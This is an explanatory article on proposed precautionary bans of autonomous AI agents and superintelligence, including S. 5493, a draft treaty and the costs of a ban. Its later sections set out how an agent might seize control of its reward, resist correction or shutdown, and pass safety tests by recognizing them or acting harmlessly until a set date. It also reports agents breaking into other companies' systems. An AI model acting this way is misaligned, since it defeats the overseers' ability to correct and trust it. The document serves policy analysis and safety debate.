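# Banning autonomous AI agents as a precaution, and what such a ban would cost

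## What does it mean to ban autonomous agents as a precaution?

A precautionary ban on autonomous AI agents is a law against building or using software that pursues goals without step-by-step human direction, passed before anyone has shown that such software causes catastrophe. Researchers, campaigners and, in 2026, members of the US Congress have proposed such bans or similar ones. They fear that people will lose control of a system that can act alone, and that it will do enormous harm before anyone can stop it. A ban would also stop the useful work that agents do. Most of that work so far is in software, but their developers hope for much more, including faster medical research.

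### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that receives a goal, makes its own plan and carries out the steps with tools. A tool here is a function that lets the software read or change something outside itself, such as a calendar, a web browser or a bank account. Most current agents are large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) connected to such tools.

Suppose a manager asks an AI to move Thursday's budget meeting to a time next week that everyone can make, and to book a room. A chatbot that only answers would offer advice or draft an email for the manager to send. An agent with access to the five attendees' calendars finds that everyone is free on Tuesday at ten. It checks the booking system and finds that every large enough room is taken then, so it returns to the calendars and picks Tuesday at two. It then books the room, sends new invitations, cancels the old meeting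 and reports back. From one instruction, the agent decided for itself what to do when the rooms were full, and it cancelled the old meeting without anyone's approval.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into those for perception, reasoning and action. Reading the calendars is perception, comparing them is reasoning, and sending the invitations is action. Action tools matter most to the debate about a ban because they let an agent act on its errors, for example by buying a bad investment that a chatbot could only recommend. Stein tracked publicly available tools from November 2024 to February 2026 and found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. These figures are based on downloads, not on what agents did with the tools afterwards, so they measure use only roughly.

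Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person choosing or approving each step. It comes in degrees, and users can often adjust it. Stein points out that the voice assistants Siri and Alexa ask for the user's input at most steps, while users can configure Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to complete many steps from a single prompt. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, which includes the meeting agent, programmers fix which functions exist and the model determines which to run, when and how. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build systems at this fifth level.

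*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *ASTELD* (2026) uses a fairly strict test, under which an autonomous agent keeps a memory from one interaction to the next, plans in several steps, uses external tools and can act without approval for each step. This disagreement makes research results hard to compare, but it is a more serious problem for legislators because people need to know what a criminal law forbids.

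### What makes a ban precautionary

The precautionary principle holds that lack of proof of a serious danger is no reason to put off preventing it. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) traces the principle to European environmental law and bioethics. A precautionary prohibition is a ban on building or using a technology, adopted while its danger is still uncertain. Whether a ban is precautionary depends on the evidence available when lawmakers act, not on how strict the ban is. Asbestos bans were not precautionary, because governments adopted them after doctors had documented deaths from asbestos. A ban on AI agents today would be precautionary, at least where the feared harm is a catastrophe.

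Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that a bill now before the US Senate would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true of every precautionary ban, and supporters could accept it because they want to act before harm occurs. The objection has force only if the possible harm is too unlikely, or the ban too costly, to justify acting first.

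### Bans, moratoria and licences

People use "ban" for several kinds of rules. A permanent ban has no end date, and only a new law can undo it. A moratorium ends on a set date or when someone meets its lifting condition, which states what they must show and to whom. Under licensing, the activity is illegal by default, but a regulator can approve particular systems or developers. A ban on one use leaves the technology otherwise legal. For example, a legislature might allow agents to write software but forbid them to move money.

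One proposal can combine several of these. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026).

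A moratorium can amount to a permanent ban if nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording allows both readings because it sets no date and does not specify who would judge whether the conditions hold.

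A ban can also apply to either development or deployment. A development ban stops people from building or training a system, while a deployment ban lets them build and study it but not sell it or put it to work. A deployment ban may be enough if the danger lies in what customers do with agents, but only a development ban addresses a system that could do serious harm during testing inside the company that made it.

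Banning development and banning deployment would also affect users differently. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months, and Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover systems already on the market. Users would have lost nothing at first, but better systems would have reached them later. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban both the development and the deployment of superintelligence, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

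### Two ways to be wrong

Lawmakers who act early act without knowing whether the danger is real. Their choice can turn out in four ways.

| | Agents would have caused a catastrophe | Agents would have been safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawmakers ban agents** | The ban prevents the catastrophe | **False alarm:** people lose the benefits and gain no safety |
| **Lawmakers allow agents** | **Missed warning:** the catastrophe happens | People get the benefits safely |

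Lawmakers can raise a false alarm, by restricting something that was safe enough, or miss a warning, by failing to restrict something dangerous. With the same evidence, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If they ban on slight suspicion, they will miss few dangers but raise many false alarms, and demanding strong proof has the opposite effect. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and lawmakers have to choose whether to have a ban in the meantime.

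A missed warning is easier to see than a false alarm, because it leads to a disaster with a date, a cause and named victims. The victims of a false alarm include the patient who dies of an illness that a drug would have cured if the research had gone ahead. The family never learns that a law played a part, and no investigator could prove that it did. Officials can therefore expect an inquiry if they allow a disaster, but will probably hear nothing if they delay a cure. A ban also makes it hard to find evidence that it was unnecessary. While it is in force, people would see no catastrophe caused by an agent, whether the ban had prevented one or had been pointless.

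Before any disaster, however, the victims of a missed warning are equally hypothetical, while the companies that would lose business are real and can make themselves heard. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a complaint by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that a proposed Californian safety law would push developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the victims. So the harm from false alarms being hard to see is a reason to look carefully for it, but doesn't show that governments act on false alarms more often than they miss real dangers.

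### Forgone benefit

The most easily overlooked harm of a ban is the forgone benefit, the good that the technology would have done while it was banned. Suppose a new drug would save 2,000 lives a year once available, and that it would take three years to develop if AI agents did much of the research but eight years if humans worked without them. A permanent ban on agents would delay the drug by five years, so the forgone benefit would be 10,000 lives. A two-year moratorium would delay it by two years, reducing the forgone benefit to 4,000 lives.

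Now suppose that AI which only answers questions could help the human researchers find the drug in year four. Either ban then delays the drug by only one year, and the forgone benefit falls to 2,000 lives. This benefit is the difference between outcomes with and without the ban, which is usually much smaller than the whole value of the drug. It depends on how long the ban lasts and how good the next-best method is. The same arithmetic applies to money and working time, which make up much of what agents now offer.

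### From relinquishment to legislation

Calls to give up dangerous technologies before they do harm are older than today's AI. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Their products could copy themselves, and small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. Joy rejected defensive shields and an escape into space, and concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

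Joy's essay acknowledges the benefits that might be lost: genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases, and the three technologies together could lengthen the average life. Its main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, later embodied in an international treaty. That precedent is weaker than it looks as a guide to what would be lost, because a country that gives up germ weapons gives up little that its citizens would have bought. Joy also recognized that the newer technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, so checking that everyone had given them up would require inspection on an unprecedented scale. Opponents answered within weeks, and *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed the idea as unrealistic.

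Joy wrote about machines that did not yet exist, whereas the open letter of 22 March 2023 concerned a product that people were already using. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). The companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to stop and that executives were in a "race to the bottom". The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation and listed the hearings and draft laws that followed. That is the organiser's own assessment, and the timing does not establish that the letter caused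 the hearings or draft laws.

In 2025, the calls for a ban split over what to target. Mitchell and colleagues targeted agents themselves, which programmers could already choose to build, and argued that risks to people grow as people give up more control. They based this on a review of products and earlier research, not on experiments. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence followed on 22 October (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and targeted a level of ability that AI had not reached. A later newsletter from the institute put the number of signatures at almost 65,000.

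In spring 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. That bill would restrict agents only indirectly, by restricting buildings and computing hardware. In September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. His office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI broke into other companies' systems. These cases are evidence that agents can escape control, but they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is, so the bill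 remains precautionary.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposed international controls on AI. In November, Casar began arguing for a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds a better AI that then does the same.

Casar, like Joy, expects good things from the technology. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports his excitement about possible medical breakthroughs and an assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Supporters of a ban can therefore agree with opponents that it gives up benefits and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. In the drug example, a permanent ban loses 10,000 lives. If it also removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, it saves 10,000 lives on average, as many as it loses. The ban would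 lose ten times as many lives as it saves if the chance were one in a thousand, and save ten times as many as it loses if the chance were one in ten. For real agents, nobody has measured either the chance of disaster or the full benefit a ban would give up, but legislators still have to decide whether avoiding the danger is worth losing the benefit.

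## What would the proposals forbid, and which present systems would they catch?

A ban works only if programmers and courts can tell which systems it covers. The proposals published since 2024 define their targets by how the software behaves, how capable it is, or how much computing went into making it, so a product covered by one proposal is often exempt under another. Most of the proposals would not cover driverless taxis, even though they operate autonomously, while several would cover the coding agents that programmers already use every day.

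### Bans on a kind of agent

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made one of the earliest detailed proposals in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They target "long-term planning agents", meaning software that makes plans and prefers those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Governments would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. The ban applies to development because the researchers doubt that anyone could safely test a very capable long-term planning agent.

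"Long-term" refers to how far ahead an agent plans, not how long it runs. An investment program that runs for one second a year is planning for the long term if it buys the shares it expects to be worth most in 2060. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans only its route around the next room is planning for the short term, even if it works daily for ten years. For cases in between, a regulator would have to decide how many days or years ahead count as long-term, and what level of capability is too high.

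Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at systems that write and run their own code. A shop's program that passes each customer's email to a language model could fall at any of their five levels, depending on what the model does. At the first level, the model writes a summary and the program prints it. At the second, the model labels the email a complaint or an order, and the program follows one of two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, the model picks a tool, such as the refund function, and fills in the amount. At the fourth, it also decides after each step whether to take another, so it might look up the order, issue the refund and then write to the customer. At the fifth, if no existing function does what the customer wants, the model writes a new program and runs it.

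Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as being in control only at the fifth level, because programmers no longer limit what the software can do. They want developers to build "semi-autonomous" systems instead, in which people keep some control. Their proposal is addressed to developers and includes no regulator or penalty.

But they describe the fifth level in two different ways. Their table of levels counts any model that "creates & executes new code" as fully autonomous. Their text describes systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", which is a much smaller group. Suppose an agent writes a ten-line script to add up a column of figures and runs it in a sealed-off part of the computer with no internet connection. That agent is fully autonomous according to the table but not the text.

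A legislature turning this proposal into law would have to choose between the table and the text. Following the table would ban nearly every coding agent on the market, since they write and run code. Following the text would spare agents that work inside limits, but the law would then need to define a limit. A developer could claim that an instruction such as "do not touch other folders" is a predefined constraint, although the agent might ignore it. A sealed-off computer is a stronger constraint, but agents sometimes get out of those too. A workable rule would probably have to specify which barriers count and who checks that they hold.

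### Bans on superintelligence

The public statement of October 2025 would prohibit any AI that reaches superintelligence, however the software works. It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or what would happen to someone who broke it. No current product would have to leave the market unless someone showed that it was already superintelligent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn that demand into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think may take decades. An executive council, with those two countries as its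 first members, would govern the agreement. The coalition would use sanctions and visa bans to press countries that refused to comply, and would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary.

Nobody can measure how close an unbuilt model would come to superintelligence, so the draft agreement limits the computing used to train it. Engineers can estimate in advance how many operations (additions and multiplications) a training run will take. The agreement would prohibit new runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval.

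This ceiling is lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models under the agreement, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

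The amount of computing is also an unreliable guide to ability. As researchers improve training methods, they can get a more capable model from the same 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on algorithms. This restriction covers what scientists may study and publish, and it would be harder to define than a limit on operations. A method that reduces the computing needed for training might help a hospital build a small diagnostic model and also help a large company approach superintelligence.

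The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip does about 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. A university group could therefore train small models on its own hardware, but would need permission for a run of more than a few weeks.

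In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

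In an interview carried by California Insider, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti said countries should prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors, while leaving "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched. Miotti defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A program might meet this definition without outperforming people at nearly everything. For example, it might be able to break into power stations and copy itself from one to the next, but write poorly.

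### The bill before the US Senate

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) combines all of these methods. It would ban superintelligence, defined by ability and by danger, ban certain traits, and pause training above a computing threshold.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports a definition of superintelligence that covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A general-purpose model that writes, translates and programs about as well as most people could plausibly have met that description already.

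The narrower wording still doesn't specify which people a model would be compared with. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks but lose to a specialist at nearly all of them. The result also depends on how a court would divide mental work into domains. A model that drafts contracts well but argues badly might fail if the court treats law as one domain, but might succeed at twelve tasks if the court divides law into twenty.

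Below superintelligence, the bill prohibits systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

- the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it
- the capacity to hack into computers
- the capacity to give "uplift", or added help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
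- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and "deploy" includes use inside the company that made the system. A developer therefore could not avoid the ban by keeping a model off the market.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is ten times the ceiling in the draft international agreement, so a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would violate the agreement but not be covered by the American pause. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI,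 and would have to submit its plans before starting development.

This condition for lifting the pause depends on whether the department is ready, not on whether the technology is safe. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could fill them quickly and issue weak rules. The 2025 statement's condition does concern safety, but the statement doesn't say who would decide whether it has been met. The bill's ban on superintelligence itself has no lifting condition, so even a convincing demonstration of safety would not end it.

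Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects to this. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country acting alone goes too far. Sanders and Casar could reply that a later Congress can repeal any law, and that their bill instructs the government to seek an international ban. But repeal takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, and is much harder to obtain than a regulator's approval.

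Individuals who violated the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, though the sponsors' summary does not define it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The bill lapses if it has not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

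| Proposal | What it would forbid | Stage | Who decides | When it ends | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-term planning agents** (*Science*, 2024) | Sufficiently capable agents that plan for distant goals | Development, with controls on the resources for it | Regulators | No end date | Left to governments |
| **Fully autonomous agents** (2025) | Agents that write and run their own code | Development | Developers | No end date | None |
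| **Superintelligence statement** (2025) | Superintelligence | Development | Nobody named | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | None |
| **Draft international agreement** (2025) | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Development | A council led by the US and China | When people can develop superintelligence safely | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of projects |
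| **S. 5493, ban** (2026) | Superintelligence, and systems with a precursor trait | Development and deployment | A new federal department | No end date | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| **S. 5493, pause** (2026) | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Development | The same department | When the department has its staff and rules; charters afterwards | As above |

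### Five present systems

Four of these definitions are specific enough to test on existing products. The table below applies them to a driverless taxi, an agent that writes and tests software, a program that predicts protein shapes, a group of AI agents searching together for a mathematical proof, and a customer-service bot that can look up orders and issue refunds.

| | Long-term planning agents | Fully autonomous agents | S. 5493 | Draft international agreement |
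|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driverless taxi** | No | No | Probably not | Existing software stays; large new training runs need approval |
| **Coding agent** | Unclear | Yes by the table, depends on its limits by the text | Probably yes, if it runs on a leading model | Existing model stays; no successor above the ceiling |
| **Protein-structure predictor** | No | No | Unclear | As for the taxi |
| **Mathematics search** | Unclear | As for the coding agent | Probably yes, if it runs on a leading model | Allowed, unless it does forbidden research |
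| **Customer-service bot** | No | No | Depends on the model inside it | Allowed |

A ban on Mitchell and colleagues' fifth level, "fully autonomous" agents, would catch a coding agent but not a self-driving taxi, the reverse of what most people would expect. A coding agent reaches that level, as their table defines it, the first time it writes a script and runs it, even if a programmer is watching and can stop it at any moment. A taxi drives for hours without human approval of any turn and can kill a pedestrian, but it never reaches the fifth level because its software does not write new programs. (Elsewhere they do use "fully autonomous" in its everyday sense, for vehicles being tested.) Their scale measures how much of the program's behavior the model determines, which has little to do with how closely anyone supervises it or how much damage a mistake would do.

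Under the *Science* proposal, the coding agent is hard to classify because how distant its goal is depends on what the customer asks it to do. Fixing a fault may take an hour or a day, but a company might also ask the agent to maintain a product and keep customers satisfied for the next two years. A regulator who examined only the model could not tell which use a customer would choose. Regulators might instead ask whether the developer trained the model by rewarding results that came long after its actions. That test would be more consistent, because the answer is the same for every customer, but it could miss a model that learned to plan in some other way.

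In the mathematics search, a coordinating agent might divide a theorem into hundreds of smaller claims and give each to a different agent to work on for ten minutes. Together the agents would pursue one goal for weeks, though none of them plans far ahead. The definition describes a single piece of software, so developers could escape it by building many agents that each plan only a short way ahead, unless regulators counted the group as one agent. Regulators would then need a rule for when separate programs become a group, because nobody would call two companies' agents one agent when they negotiate a contract with each other.

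Counting training operations avoids these questions but raises others. The mathematics search might run thousands of copies of a model without new training. The draft agreement would allow this, even if the copies together could do far more than one alone. The protein predictor has no goal and takes no actions, yet a new version would need approval if its training passed 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to adjust the thresholds, and an exemption for medical models would be an obvious adjustment. Inspectors would then have to judge what a model is for, which counting operations was meant to avoid.

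S. 5493 could catch the protein predictor by a different route, its ban on systems that can give uplift in designing biological weapons. Researchers who know a protein's shape can design a drug to fit it, and the same knowledge might help someone design a toxin. Whether the ban applies depends on how much help counts as uplift, since even a textbook gives some. The developer's best defence would be that predicting protein shapes could not "lead to" superintelligence, so the system cannot be a precursor. But that defence may fail if a court reads the six listed traits as automatically meeting the definition.

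Whether a ban catches the customer-service bot can depend on whether "system" means the finished product or the model inside it. Suppose a shop builds its bot on a leading general-purpose model that can also write attacks on computer networks, but gives the bot only two tools, one for finding orders and one for refunds. The bot cannot hack anything, even though the underlying model can. If the law covers only finished products, a developer can keep a dangerous model legal by selling it only inside harmless ones. A law that covers the model would force the shop to withdraw its bot and rebuild it on a weaker model because of abilities the bot never uses.

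That may be a small loss for a shop, since handling refunds takes little intelligence, but a company whose agents write software is paying for the model's general ability.

### Does the bill outlaw models already in use?

Reason's main objection to S. 5493 is that, by its sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop now. The bill's first precursor trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they warned that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of banned traits.

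Recent evidence supports the claim about research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to using AI in research and development. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounted for most of the increase, then AI alone raised the rate by more than 50%.

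Reason acknowledges that it is debatable whether this is "greatly" accelerating research. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks with easily defined success, and progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. The estimate also describes a whole company, with its staff, its chips and many copies of its models, whereas the bill applies to the capacity of a particular system. A prosecutor would have to show how much of the acceleration came from the model in question. But "automate" sets no minimum, as Reason points out, so a model that carries out even one part of AI research by itself might qualify. A coding agent that runs a batch of experiments overnight arguably does this.

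A ban on the capacity to deceive humans may cover even more systems. Any language model that can write a spy novel can write a convincing lie, and a program that plays poker has to bluff. Lawmakers presumably mean systems that mislead their developers to avoid correction. But the word "capacity" doesn't separate those systems from the others, because a model that can bluff at cards has at least some of the skill needed to bluff an inspector.

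Sanders and Casar could answer Reason in several ways, most directly by accepting that the bill would cover present models. They cited what those models can do when they announced the bill, so it would be strange if it did not cover them. On this view, covering them is the purpose of the bill, and the remaining dispute is whether they are dangerous enough to justify it. This answer is consistent, but it makes Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI less comforting than it sounds. Small models, specialized programs and older chatbots might still be allowed, but the models behind the most useful agents would not.

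They could also point out that a company could remove the banned capability from a model that breaks the law instead of scrapping the model. In their summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. Removal may be realistic for some knowledge about weapons, which a customer-service bot or a coding agent can do without. It is much less realistic for AI research, which consists largely of writing programs, running them and interpreting the results. Removing the ability to do that would remove most of what makes a coding agent useful.

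A third answer is that the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence limits every item on the list. On this reading, bluffing at poker would not count because it could not lead to superintelligence, while deceiving a safety inspector might. Courts do sometimes read broad lists in light of their purpose. But a company deciding whether to train a model would still have to guess how a court would later read the list, and a wrong guess could mean prison.

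The penalties make the uncertainty worse because, according to Reason, they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. An engineer who trains a general-purpose model knows that it may turn out to be good at hacking or AI research, so going ahead might already be reckless. Supporters can fairly respond that the law treats other dangerous activities this way, and that a rule limited to intentional violations would excuse anyone who avoided finding out what their model could do. Casar told Roll Call that letting companies set safety commitments by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Most of those industries, however, have written standards that an engineer can look up, whereas S.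 5493 would ban the traits first and leave the rules to be written by a department that does not yet exist.

More precise drafting could meet part of the objection. A law could say whether "system" means the model or the product, and could count a trait only when a system passes a named test, such as completing a set share of an AI company's research tasks without help or breaking into a practice network that most human experts can't break into. Such tests go out of date, and developers can train models to fail them on purpose, so the department would have to keep replacing the tests. But developers could find out beforehand what the law required, which is impossible with a word like "greatly".

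Casar's narrower proposal would face the same problem. In an interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" to stop recursive self-improvement from continuing unchecked until people have better control of the situation, and thought it might attract Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. AI now suggests lines of code to researchers, runs experiments for them and proposes what to try next. A ban would have to specify which of these steps a company may hand over to AI, and whether it may hand over all of them if a person approves the finished model.

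## Why ban agents before they have caused a catastrophe?

Legislators usually wait for some evidence of harm before they ban a product. The boldest argument for banning agents sooner is that proof of danger from the most capable ones would come too late to be useful. More ordinary arguments are that software makes mistakes and that people lose track of tasks they delegate. Each argument depends mainly on one premise. In 2026, agents that several companies were testing broke into other organizations' computer systems, and those cases provide a partial test of some of these premises.

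### The incentive to take control

Companies train many agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program scores what the software does and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Researchers call the score a reward. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that a capable agent would gain by removing people's control over its reward:

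1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward over a long period.
2. People control that reward and can withhold it.
3. The agent would therefore expect more reward if it controlled the reward itself and nobody could interfere.
4. It is capable of taking control if it gets the opportunity.
5. Tests cannot reliably show in advance whether it would do so.
6. Developers should therefore not build such an agent until they have some other way to know that it is safe.

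Suppose a company gives an agent one point for each customer complaint it settles. If the agent can also reach the database that stores the points, it can award itself a million, but the company will correct the score as soon as anyone notices. To keep the points, the agent has to prevent that correction. Cheating on the score therefore gives the agent a reason to resist people, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. Cohen and colleagues extend this reasoning to agents that plan over the long term in general, since an agent can't pursue a distant goal after people have switched it off.

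Cohen described a more technical version in an interview with Kraus, who hosted the Center for AI Policy's podcast. He assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. The agent must also not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and must be able to experiment with tampering without giving up much. If such an agent has a workable way to take over, Cohen expects it to do so. It would then keep using energy to make interruption less likely, because the chance of interruption never falls to zero, and human extinction would be a likely side effect.

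Cohen does not predict that anyone will build this agent, so the danger depends mainly on premise 1. People also learn from something like reward, yet many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose. Cohen admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. An opponent can therefore argue that if learning from reward did not make people pursue reward above everything else, it might not make software do so either. Cohen answers that reinforcement learning exists to make an agent maximize reward, and that agents open to every way of getting it will probably perform best in a complicated world.

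Premise 1 also fits some systems better than others. In 2024, Cohen regarded chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human writing, and considered pure imitators much safer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes large reinforcement learning runs for its newest models, so that reassurance now applies less than it did. The phrase "over a long period" also matters, because Cohen has designed an agent that works in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. It would have no reason to change the outside world, since any effect there would come too late to affect its reward. Cohen thinks people could build it, but it couldn't interact quickly with the economy, which would make it inconvenient for some uses.

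### Why passing a test might prove little

Premise 5 makes the worry about incentives an argument for a ban. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley research center where Cohen was a fellow, raises the question of how testers can learn whether an AI would bypass human control without giving it the chance. An agent given a real chance might take it, while one that recognizes a fake chance does best by behaving well, because developers release only the agents that pass. Cohen told Kraus that tricking agents with fake chances might work for years and fill hundreds of papers, then fail as soon as an agent could recognize the trick.

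A dangerous agent might pass a safety test without recognizing that it is being tested. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives the example of an agent that behaves harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time people are already using it.

Tests would still be useful, because an agent that fails one reveals a problem. A pass is less informative because a safe agent and a cunning one would both pass, but for the same reason it isn't evidence of danger. Anyone who fears an agent that has passed every test needs a separate reason, which Cohen and colleagues find in the incentive described in premises 1 to 3. If those premises are wrong, premise 5 shows only that people don't know whether the agent is safe, which is true of most new technology.

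Researchers might also find evidence of safety that doesn't depend on an agent's behavior, by proving from its design that it is safe or by reading its aims from its internal activity. Cohen would relax the ban if science made this possible, but present methods are not good enough. When Anthropic used them in 2026 on models that had attacked real companies, the methods gave only weak evidence about whether the models' stated reasons matched what was happening inside them. Cohen accepts that, until then, a ban would stop some agents that would have been safe, and is not optimistic about drawing the ban's boundary tightly.

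### Risks that grow as people give up control

Mitchell and colleagues argue against fully autonomous agents without assuming that an agent would try to seize anything:

1. As a system becomes more autonomous, people control less of what it does.
2. For most of the things people value, less control means more risk.
3. Full autonomy brings no clear benefit to set against that risk.
4. Developers should therefore stop short of full autonomy.

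To support premise 2, they collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and earlier research. They drew up a list of 14 values from these statements. For each value, they judged whether the risk comes from the underlying model and so exists at every level of autonomy, whether autonomy increases the risk, or whether autonomy brings both benefits and risks.

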